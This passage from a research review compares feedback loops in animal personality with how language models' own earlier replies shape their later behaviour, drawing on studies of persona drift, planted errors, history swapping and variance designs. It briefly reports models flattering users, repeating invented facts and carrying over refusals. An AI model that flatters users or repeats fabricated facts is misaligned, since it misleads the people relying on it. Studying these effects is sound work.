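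Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student lost most of the symptoms within 14 replies. The researchers tried three kinds of reminder:

| Reminder | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its character | 22–27% |
| The full character description again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the symptoms that had changed | 87% |

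None of the reminders stopped the decline. The software sent the two simpler kinds either on a fixed schedule or only when the score had moved by more than about 4.3 points. Waiting for drift gave no overall advantage, perhaps because the character had already drifted by the time the reminder arrived. The specific instructions worked best, but the software sent them only when it detected drift, and they also gave the model new information about its recent behaviour, so the experiment does not show which part of the method made the difference.

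The software removed each reminder after one reply, but that reply stayed in the history. With two-sentence reminders on a fixed schedule, the score fell by an average of 0.6 points over intervals that included a reminder and by 4.8 points over the others. The intervals without a reminder include the steep initial decline, which exaggerates the contrast. If one in-character reply strongly reinforced the next, the benefit should have lasted longer. A positive loop could still exist, because several out-of-character replies in the history could have offset the effect of each improved one.

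Scores from separate conversations did not spread apart either. Without reminders, their standard deviation fell from 7.7 to 6.4 as the average dropped. This is consistent with a return to a common default, but scores near zero also have less room to differ.

### Planting mistakes in the history

The cleanest evidence about a model's own output comes from an arithmetic task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, the user sent one word and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would take 69 turns to reach that point.

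To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake could not lower the score just by being carried forward.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted mistakes in the history rose. The histories all had the same number of turns, so the length of the conversation can't explain the drop. Very large models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct answers, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model good at continuing a pattern will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

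The experiment shows that past mistakes cause new ones, and in ordinary use the software adds each new mistake to the context, so the feedback is positive. The second half of the loop, in which behaviour changes the internal state, is difficult to demonstrate in red knots, but chatbots are built to work this way.

Positive feedback can prolong chance differences between separate runs without widening them, as it can in animals. If the chance of a mistake were 2% plus half the share of earlier replies with mistakes, the error rate would settle at 4%, twice what it would be without feedback. A run with an unlucky start would do worse than the others, but its expected disadvantage would shrink to about a tenth of its size between the tenth reply and the thousandth. If nine tenths of that share were added instead of half, the error rate would settle at 20%, and about 63% of the disadvantage would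 remain at the thousandth reply. Sinha and colleagues planted the histories, so their experiment is better evidence for the sign of the feedback than for its long-term effect on separate runs.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers in their new reasoning. For models without this reasoning stage, removing older parts of the history reduced the effect, but telling them to check their answers did not fully remove it.

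Task difficulty also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same Qwen3 family could maintain a written counter where the running total had failed. The counter only went up by one each turn, whereas the total required looking up a number and adding it.

### From mistakes to manners

Researchers have planted answers in personality tests as well as in arithmetic problems. *CAPE* (2025) gave models a questionnaire with 120 items and five possible answers to each. The models normally chose option (c) only two or three times. The researchers then changed the conversation history so that the model appeared to have answered (c) every time.

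All the models chose (c) more often after that, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time. The others still gave a mixture of answers, so their weights or the questions still affected what they chose. This is positive feedback again, but it may have little to do with character, since a model can copy a run of identical letters without taking on the traits they stand for.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) reports that refusing a request and flattering the user carried over strongly from one turn to the next, while inventing facts carried over only weakly. Carry-over is calculated from the probability of a behaviour after each kind of previous turn. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the time after a refusal and 10% of the time after a normal answer. The difference, 0.7, works like the multiplier in the equations for animals. After five turns, a refusal is only 0.7⁵, or about 17 percentage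 points, more likely in a conversation that began with a refusal than in one that began with a normal answer. So even strong carry-over can fade within a short conversation. Carry-over can also come from the user, since someone who has just made one forbidden request may well make another.

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code-writing models, with up to 7 billion weights, often produced a near copy of their failed program when they could see it. They did better when they started afresh without seeing it. Asking them to explain the failure first made copying less common, but the smallest model still solved 6.1 percentage points fewer problems than when it started afresh. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small agents that similarly repeat a command just after it has failed.

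### Removing a model's replies from real conversations

Newer and larger models also copy earlier replies, though perhaps not very often. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 729 replies within 150 recorded conversations between people and ChatGPT. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 14.3% of the replies for wrongly carrying over something from an earlier one, and the researchers checked some of these by hand.

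In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a map, and later asked for code that used a different method, t-SNE. The model's new code wrongly kept a setting from the UMAP code. In other cases, the model repeated an invented fact or stuck with an earlier approach after the user asked for a different one.

Huang and colleagues then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and kept the user's messages. They retested the 96 cases in the three most common categories, and the problem disappeared in every one. This rules out length as the cause, but the perfect result was partly to be expected, because an invented fact can't carry over from a deleted reply. The researchers also retested only replies with a known problem, some of which might have come out right on a second attempt even with the original history.

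The earlier replies came from the recordings, not from GPT-5.2, but it still treated them as its own. In one test with unrelated text, it apologised for sending garbage in its earlier replies. Apparently, a reply can have this influence just because of its position in the context, which fits Luo and Laban's finding that labels matter.

Long replies also seem to encourage more long replies, as expected in a positive feedback loop. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, the models' new replies became about 25% shorter, and often better. With the full replies in the context, the models tended to repeat what they had already said.

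However, not every answer depended much on the model's own earlier replies. About 36% of the users' later messages made sense without any of the preceding conversation. Removing all the model's earlier replies lowered the quality of new replies only modestly, and they stayed on topic about as well as before. The feedback loop has little chance to build up if the user keeps changing the subject.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) confirms that the content of a model's earlier replies affects its later performance. The researchers replayed the same user messages but replaced the model's replies with neutral ones, and later performance changed even when the neutral replies were as long as the originals. The effect on the study's scale was +0.223 for one kind of task and −0.133 for coding, and it varied between models. The scale measures success at the tasks rather than character. Copying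 an earlier approach can help or hurt performance depending on how good the approach was, so an effect in either direction is compatible with positive feedback.

### Long coding sessions

If a model's own replies slowly caused its behaviour to drift, the drift should be easiest to see in long sessions. *ContextEcho* used 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, one of which contained 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points in that session, the researchers copied the context and asked each of 23 models questions such as what its favourite programming language was. They discarded the copy afterwards so that the questions could not affect the rest of the session.

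A model might say it has no preferences in a new conversation, but choose Python and explain why after hours of coding. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. The researchers defined drift as the score after meaningless filler text minus the score after a real session of the same length.

Drift was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models from ten organisations. It was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5, close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1, and slightly negative for a small Cohere model. Among the newer models, added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

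The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on which model does the scoring. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by an average of 0.165 points according to the main judge, but the averages from five different judges differed even in direction. The judges agreed more closely on which models drifted more than others. Counts of features such as hedging and expressions of preference, made without a judge, showed the same kind of shift in the session with 9,643 steps.

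Across the 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. A positive feedback loop could have reached its limit early, but the pattern can also be explained without one, because the models could simply have been responding to the kind of conversation they were in.

Two further results favour that simpler explanation. Shuffled sessions and sessions about unrelated work changed the models' answers about as much as the original session did, so the exact sequence of earlier replies was not essential. Context compaction, in which the software summarises the older part of a long history, barely affected the drift, which changed by an average of −0.03 points over 169 compactions. If the exact wording of old replies had been maintaining the drift, replacing those replies with a summary should have reduced it.

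The experiment could not fully test the feedback loop, because the models read a transcript that a Claude model had helped to write, and their own answers never became part of their later context. They were like animals on set rations, whose behaviour does not affect how much food they get. The experiment did not test drift in all 23 models' own sessions.

A short reminder brought nearly all the models close to the top score. It stated that the model was an AI assistant without preferences and gave an example of a correctly formatted answer. Models that had hardly drifted also scored higher afterwards, and on other formatting tasks an exchange with the same structure but no reminder worked just as well. The reminder therefore seems to act as a general reset. It lasted longer than the ones Leins and colleagues used and did not detectably fade over the periods tested, perhaps because it stayed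 in the context. It also included two scripted replies in the model's name, and copying these may have helped the effect last.

Reasoning protected Qwen3 from its arithmetic mistakes, but it does not clearly protect models here. In *ContextEcho*, some reasoning models were among those that drifted most, and others were among those that drifted least. A model can recalculate a sum at every turn, but it has no correct answer to check its tone against.

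### When all conversations end alike

A model's own replies influence its later behaviour most when no human is present to change the subject. Ko and Geiping compared conversations in which each model debated copies of itself, converting each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and style. The replies of different models started close together but moved apart over 20 turns, and each model settled into its own region, which the researchers call an attractor.

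These end states correspond to recognisable conversational styles. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 rebutted its partner most often, and Nemotron was both intense and very agreeable. When the copies had no side to defend, their opinions settled at a level that varied by model and did not become steadily more extreme.

Ko and Geiping support their claim of separate end states with a score that divides the distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies. All the scores were above 1 (1.50 to 4.08), which they take as a sign of separation. But any two groups would score above 1, because the distance between their members includes the spread within both. Two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

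The repeated runs are better evidence. When the researchers ran selected debates three times with different random choices, each debate ended in a similar place, and models still differed from one another when given neutral roles. So chance differences between runs did not lead copies of one model to very different outcomes. The researchers did not try the harder test of starting the same model in strongly contrasting manners to see whether it always ends in the same place.

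When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated itself, though individual pairs ranged from 68% closer to slightly further apart. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual end states, and GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. A partner can therefore move a model away from its own usual end state, but the model usually keeps some of its character.

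Ko and Geiping also describe an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. Over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols with very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy replied slightly more warmly than the other had, so a small tendency grew with every exchange.

That would be positive feedback, but it would leave almost no individuality. In the earlier example with limits, all the animals that started above the average ended at the same high state. Similarly, if a model's weights start every conversation slightly on the warm side, the loop will carry them all to the same extreme. Conversations would split into two kinds only if some started on the cold side.

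A loop can also remove individuality by pulling conversations towards the same point. Suppose two conversations start with warmth scores of 0 and 1, the model's end state is 5, and each reply removes a fifth of the remaining distance. After ten replies, the scores are 4.46 and 4.57, so the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.11. Measuring only how far each conversation moved from its start would show strong drift but miss that the two had become almost identical.

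If we treat each conversation as an individual, convergence on one end state is the opposite of personality in the biologists' sense, because it removes the lasting differences between individuals that repeatability depends on. If we treat each model as an individual instead, the same process can raise repeatability, because different models reach different end states. Those differences come from the weights, and the feedback loop only reveals them. In debates between copies of a model, the loop also runs through both speakers, so we can't tell from Ko and Geiping's results how much each copy was responding to its own replies.

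### Whether drift has a restoring force

Drift that levels off may look like negative feedback. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how much three models' predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1, which was given the user's goal and the same conversation. In one task, the user kept making requests that conflicted with the original instructions. In another, the models played customers of shops and airlines. The difference mostly stayed within a narrow range instead of growing with each turn.

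The researchers then fitted the line

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t)

where D(t) is the difference at turn t. If b is negative, a large difference tends to shrink at the next turn, which they interpret as a restoring force. The level at which D stops changing on average is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 20.4 normally and 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7.

A negative b can also arise without a feedback loop. If D has the same average at every turn and varies around it only by chance, a lower value will usually follow a high one, and b will be about −1 even though no turn affects the next. Dongre and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that drift does not always keep growing, but weak evidence that a model corrects its own drift. Their synthetic conversations were also only eight turns long, whereas the student in Leins and colleagues' experiment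 was still losing symptoms at turn 28.

A stronger test would change one of the model's replies and then let the model continue by itself. A researcher could copy one conversation a hundred times, insert a warm reply in half of the copies and a cold one in the other half, and then send the same user messages in every copy. The difference in warmth between the two halves after one, five and twenty more replies would show how long the model's own behaviour sustains it. Repeating the test with a simulated user who reacts to the model would show how much the user's reactions add to the difference.

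## How far the comparison between animals and language models holds

A language model's context differs from an animal's state in several ways. For example, a researcher can make a hundred copies of a conversation but not of a vole.

| Feature | In animals | In language models | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response rule | Genes and development fix how an animal responds to its state | Weights fix how a model responds to its context | Yes |
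| Changing state | Reserves, skill and rank change over time | The text grows with every message | Yes |
| Path from behaviour to state | Feeding raises reserves | The software adds each reply to the context | Yes |
| Why state matters | It alters survival and reproduction | It alters the probabilities of the next tokens | No |
| What shaped the response | Natural selection | Training | Only if reward works like fitness |
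| Fading | Reserves run down by themselves | Text stays exact until the software cuts or summarises it | No |
| Copying, resetting or exchanging | Impossible for an animal's whole state | Easy | No |

The first three features are enough to produce feedback. If a researcher can summarise the context as one number, such as the average bluntness of the replies so far, the equations for animals can also describe a conversation.

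The biological explanation for the feedback does not carry over. According to Sih and colleagues, selection favours positive feedback when a behaviour changes an animal's state in a way that makes repeating the behaviour more beneficial. This lets biologists predict the sign of the feedback from the local food and predators. In a chatbot, a wrong answer in the history can make another wrong answer more likely, but it does not make one more beneficial. Calling this positive feedback describes what happens without explaining why. (Some feedback in animals may be similar, since high insulin can cause overeating whether or not the animal benefits.)

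A language model's consistency within a conversation is weaker evidence of a feedback loop than lasting differences between animals in a state that fades. Fat reserves run down and unpractised skills fade, so if animals differ in them for months, something must be maintaining the difference. But a user's request for blunt criticism stays in the context word for word, so it can directly influence a reply fifty turns later even if the replies in between have no effect.

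Context is also a much broader category than energy reserves or metabolism. Copies of one model running on the same software can differ in behaviour only because of their contexts or chance, so a claim worth testing has to be more specific, such as that a model's own earlier replies keep it blunt. The claim that metabolism explains boldness in animals is already specific enough to be wrong, and the weak correlations suggest that it often is.

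### Whether training reward could play the part of fitness

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the model's replies and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring replies more likely. Reward could therefore shape how a model responds to its context, much as selection shapes how an animal responds to its state.

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training that fits the comparison quite well. The model played a human user with an assigned character. Its state was the whole conversation so far, its action was the next message, and its reward was another language model's rating of its consistency, from 0 to 1. This training made the model significantly more consistent than prompting or training on examples did.

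But the researchers rewarded consistency itself, whereas in most of the animal theories consistency is a by-product of doing what suits the animal's state. An animal whose rivals watch its fights is a closer match, because it benefits directly from being consistent, whether it always fights or never fights.

For reward to act as fitness does in a feedback loop, one reply would have to change how much reward the next one earns. If a blunt reply earns the same reward after twenty blunt replies as after none, the reward does not favour staying blunt. Researchers would also have to show that training with reward produced the feedback, by testing the model on the same conversation histories before and after that training. Models trained only to predict text already tend to continue patterns, so any positive feedback could come from that earlier training.

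The most convincing evidence would be that changing the reward reverses the feedback. In Ehlman and colleagues' model of young animals, the sign of the feedback depends on whether practice brings increasing or diminishing returns. A developer could test this in a language model by training two copies on 20-reply conversations in which the user prefers either brief or detailed answers but only hints faintly at which. One copy's reward would be the square of the number of replies in the preferred style, and the other's would be the square root of that number.

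If reward works like fitness, the first copy should choose a style early and keep to it, while the second should keep switching. If both keep to their first style equally often, their tendency to continue text better explains this consistency.

Even with a successful result, the comparison would be incomplete. In many models of animal behaviour, individuals differ because a behaviour is more beneficial when it is rare. Training does not normally reward one copy of a language model for being brief because other copies are detailed. Reward could explain why conversations that start differently stay different, but the initial differences would have to come from chance or from users.

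### Separating weights from context

To measure what the weights contribute, researchers can give several models the same set of contexts and run each pairing several times. The score of model m in context c on run r is then

score(m, c, r) = average + W(m) + C(c) + I(m, c) + e(m, c, r)

W is the effect of the weights, C is the effect of the context, and e is run-to-run noise. I is the interaction, which is any effect specific to one pairing of weights and context. For example, the same instruction might make one model much blunter and another only slightly blunter.

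The spread between repeated runs of the same model in the same context measures the noise. Each model's average over all the contexts shows the effect of its weights, and each context's average over all the models shows the effect of that context. The interaction is the variation that remains after accounting for these two effects and the noise. If researchers run each model only once in each context, they cannot tell the interaction from the noise.

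Suppose the variance in bluntness across a population of chatbots is 10, with 2 from weights, 5 from context, 1 from the interaction between weights and context, and 2 from noise. Weights alone then account for 20% of the variance.

Now suppose a researcher tests chatbots that each run on a different model and have their own permanent system prompt. The effects of weights, context and interaction stay the same from one test to the next, so the variance among chatbots is 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. The variance within each chatbot is 2, and repeatability is 8/10, or 0.8. The chatbots are that consistent, but attributing all the consistency to the weights would overstate their contribution fourfold.

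Other designs give other answers from the same four figures:

| What the researcher tests | Variance among individuals | Variance within individuals | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, each with its own lasting context | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Copies of one model, each with its own lasting context | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Different models, all with the same context | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Different models, each with a new random context at every test | 2 | 8 | 0.20 |
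| Copies of one model, all with the same context | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Field studies of animals usually resemble the first design, because each animal has its own genes and circumstances, while studies of clones resemble the second. *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, a recent experiment on crickets, compared inbred animals, which are genetically similar, with outbred ones. The variance among individuals in distance travelled was 0.81 for inbred crickets and 2.3 for outbred ones. The variance within individuals was 4.6 for inbred crickets and 3.4 for outbred ones, so repeatability was about 0.15 in the inbred group and 0.40 in the outbred group.

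Genetic differences therefore seem to matter a lot in crickets, although the estimate is uncertain. Biologists can also raise similar animals in different conditions, but they cannot give one cricket another's entire history.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the calculation for language models requires the random effects to be independent and the prompts to all measure the same thing. The shares also depend on which contexts the researcher chooses. If the effects of the contexts in the invented example were half as spread out, their variance would fall from 5 to 1.25, and the share due to weights would rise from 0.2 to 0.32 without any change in the models.

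### Studies that crossed models with prompts

Wilson and colleagues' experiment on the Moltbook forum varied the character file and the model separately, so it could not measure their interaction. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of 12 models and ten versions of a prompt, with 100 runs of each. The prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle. Some versions made only small changes, such as adding spelling mistakes, while one told the model to be a highly creative person. The researchers counted the ideas and used a program to score their originality.

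Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, gave seven language models a character with strong, moderate or mild ADHD symptoms, or no character. They worded each character three ways and ran each combination 50 times. The models described a working day and rated their own symptoms, and three of them also rated the symptoms in all the descriptions.

| Measure | Model | Prompt or character | Interaction | Remaining variation |
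|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality (Haase and colleagues) | 41% | 36% | 12% | 11% |
| Number of ideas (Haase and colleagues) | 51% | 4% | 11% | 34% |
| Self-rated symptoms (Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues) | 0.3% | 93% | not separated | 7% |
| Observed symptoms (Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues) | 3% | 90% | not separated | 7% |

An uncrossed study, in which each model always uses its own prompt, could overstate how much originality depends on the model. Originality would have had a repeatability of about 0.89 in such a study, although the models alone account for only 0.41 of the variation. For the number of ideas, the two figures would be closer, at about 0.66 and 0.51. The number of ideas therefore seems to depend much more on the model than on the prompt, at least for prompts that do not ask for a particular number.

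The ADHD study's design partly explains the large share for characters. The researchers chose characters that differed in the symptoms they measured, so a large effect of context was almost certain. Their statistical model also had no interaction term, although the language models responded differently to the characters. For the character with moderate symptoms, for example, observers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average score of 10.0 out of 36 and GPT-5.1 a score of 18.6. The study shows that a strong description can outweigh differences between language models, but not that the models have little personality of their own.

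*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (Costa, Alves and Vicente, 2025) reports a third experiment, which used a much wider range of characters. Fifteen models each played 100 characters and took a 30-question test of moral views. Each model answered every question ten times as each character, on a scale from 0 to 5.

Changing the character affected the models' answers by similar amounts, with the standard deviation of a model's average answers across characters ranging from 0.66 to 1.04. But when a model repeated a question as the same character, the typical standard deviation ranged from about 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.30 for the least consistent models. Models from the same developer were about equally consistent.

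Costa and colleagues suggest that post-training determines how steady a model is, while training on text determines how much it responds to a character. This would fit the idea that later training shapes part of the response rule, but the evidence is indirect, because models from the same developer may share much besides their post-training. Steadiness also fell rapidly when the researchers raised the temperature, a software setting that controls how randomly tokens are chosen, so even run-to-run noise does not depend only on the weights.

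### Giving one model another's history

Exchanging conversation histories is a stronger test than changing a prompt, because the history contains another model's actual behaviour. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had each of nine models write the final reply in conversations where either it or one of the others had written the earlier replies. The models answered questions about a passage in one task and followed a growing list of instructions in the other. The researchers compared how well each model did after another model's replies with how well it did after its own.

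Of the 72 possible switches between models, 16 made a statistically significant difference in the first task and 18 in the second, whereas chance would produce about four. GPT-5 nano followed all the instructions 13 percentage points more often when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies. Part of this gain may come from Claude's better replies, because the score also depended on how well the earlier model had followed the instructions.

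The researchers then split the effect of each switch into the influence of the model that began the conversation and the susceptibility of the model that finished it. Together these explained about 70% of the variation in switching effects in the first task and 74% in the second. Models' influence was moderately correlated between the two tasks (0.6), but their susceptibility was only weakly correlated (0.2). How strongly a model responds to a conversation that another model began may therefore depend on the task.

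For habits, as opposed to success, the better evidence comes from agents that work through a series of related tasks. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, let one model complete the first tasks and another continue from its records. They measured the change in a habit as

shift = (habit after the switch − recipient's usual habit) / (source's usual habit − recipient's usual habit)

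If a model that normally types 4 words per search takes over from one that typed 10, and then types 7, the shift is 3/6, or 0.5. A shift of 1 means the new model has fully adopted the previous one's habit.

When a larger Qwen model did online shopping with its own history, it mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than a smaller Qwen model did. After taking over the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model also adopted habits from the larger one. Summarising the history before the switch usually weakened these effects, which suggests the models were copying the earlier behaviour and not just using the information in it.

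The finding by Choi and colleagues seems to conflict with *ContextEcho*, where summarising old text barely changed drift. The results probably differ because *ContextEcho*'s software summarised only the older part of the history, leaving recent text for the model to copy, while Choi and colleagues summarised every past session.

Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, found that models also take on some of another model's style when they continue its conversation, although closed models, whose weights are not public, are less affected. These studies all show that histories carry behaviour from one model to another, and that the recipient's weights limit how much carries over.

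### Replacing a model's past replies

Swapping conversation histories between models shows that one model can copy another's behaviour. A researcher can test whether a model's own past replies keep its behaviour consistent by pausing a conversation and making two sets of copies. One set keeps the original history. In the other, the researcher replaces all the model's past replies with neutral text but leaves the system prompt and the user's messages unchanged. Both sets then continue with the same new user messages.

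Suppose the original conversation was blunt. If the model becomes gentler in the edited copies, that is a sign of positive feedback, as it is when a researcher replaces a single reply. If the model then stays gentle, the old replies were maintaining the bluntness. If it becomes blunt again, the weights, the instructions or the user's messages can restore the bluntness without the old replies.

The researcher has to choose the neutral text carefully. A one-word reply such as "Acknowledged" is rather curt, so a history full of such replies might keep the model curt. Deleting the replies' content may also remove information the model needs. To test manner, it would be better to keep the facts, rewrite them plainly, and try more than one plain style.

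*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* comes closest to this test, although it measured success at tasks. The researchers replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations with five models. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but there were large changes in both directions. In tasks scored as pass or fail, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures.

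Chance could account for some of those reversals, because the researchers compared each edited conversation with its original result, not with a new run of the unedited conversation. This matters more in their second experiment, which replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the models had done badly. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But each conversation had about six replies to replace, and if rerunning it unedited improved the result 10% of the time, six reruns would include at least one improvement 47% of the time. Rerunning the unedited conversations would show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

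Another experiment gives a clearer example of a behaviour that sustains itself. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 48 maths problems, revealing each one a piece at a time. In one version the context included the model's earlier replies, and in the other it included only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini's success rate was 69% with its replies in the context and 90% without them. Mistral-7B's was 6% with them and 35% without. Llama-4 Scout also did worse with its replies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

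Mistral often kept asking for more information after the user had supplied everything. It was more likely to answer when its earlier replies asking for information were removed. This looks like positive feedback, but removing the replies also shortened the context, so Şenol attributes the difference to keeping the replies in general, not specifically to their content.

### When consistency is a trait of the model

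We can reasonably call bluntness a trait of a model if the model's weights keep it blunt across the contexts in which people use it. Of the behaviours that researchers have measured by giving different models the same prompts, the number of ideas a model produces comes closest to being such a trait. The ADHD symptoms depended mostly on which character the model was assigned.

If context accounts for most of the variation, the trait belongs to the chatbot, meaning the model together with its instructions and memory. Copying those instructions to another model should then reproduce much of the behaviour. If the interaction is large, the trait belongs to a particular pairing of model and context, and describing it requires a condition, such as "blunt when told to be honest in the system prompt". If run-to-run noise is large, a single reply is weak evidence of any lasting trait.

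If a model stops being blunt when its past replies are replaced, the bluntness belonged to that conversation, even if it had lasted for hundreds of messages. But the tendency to become blunt is a trait of the model if nearly every new conversation with it becomes blunt in the same way, even though the bluntness depends on each conversation's own history.
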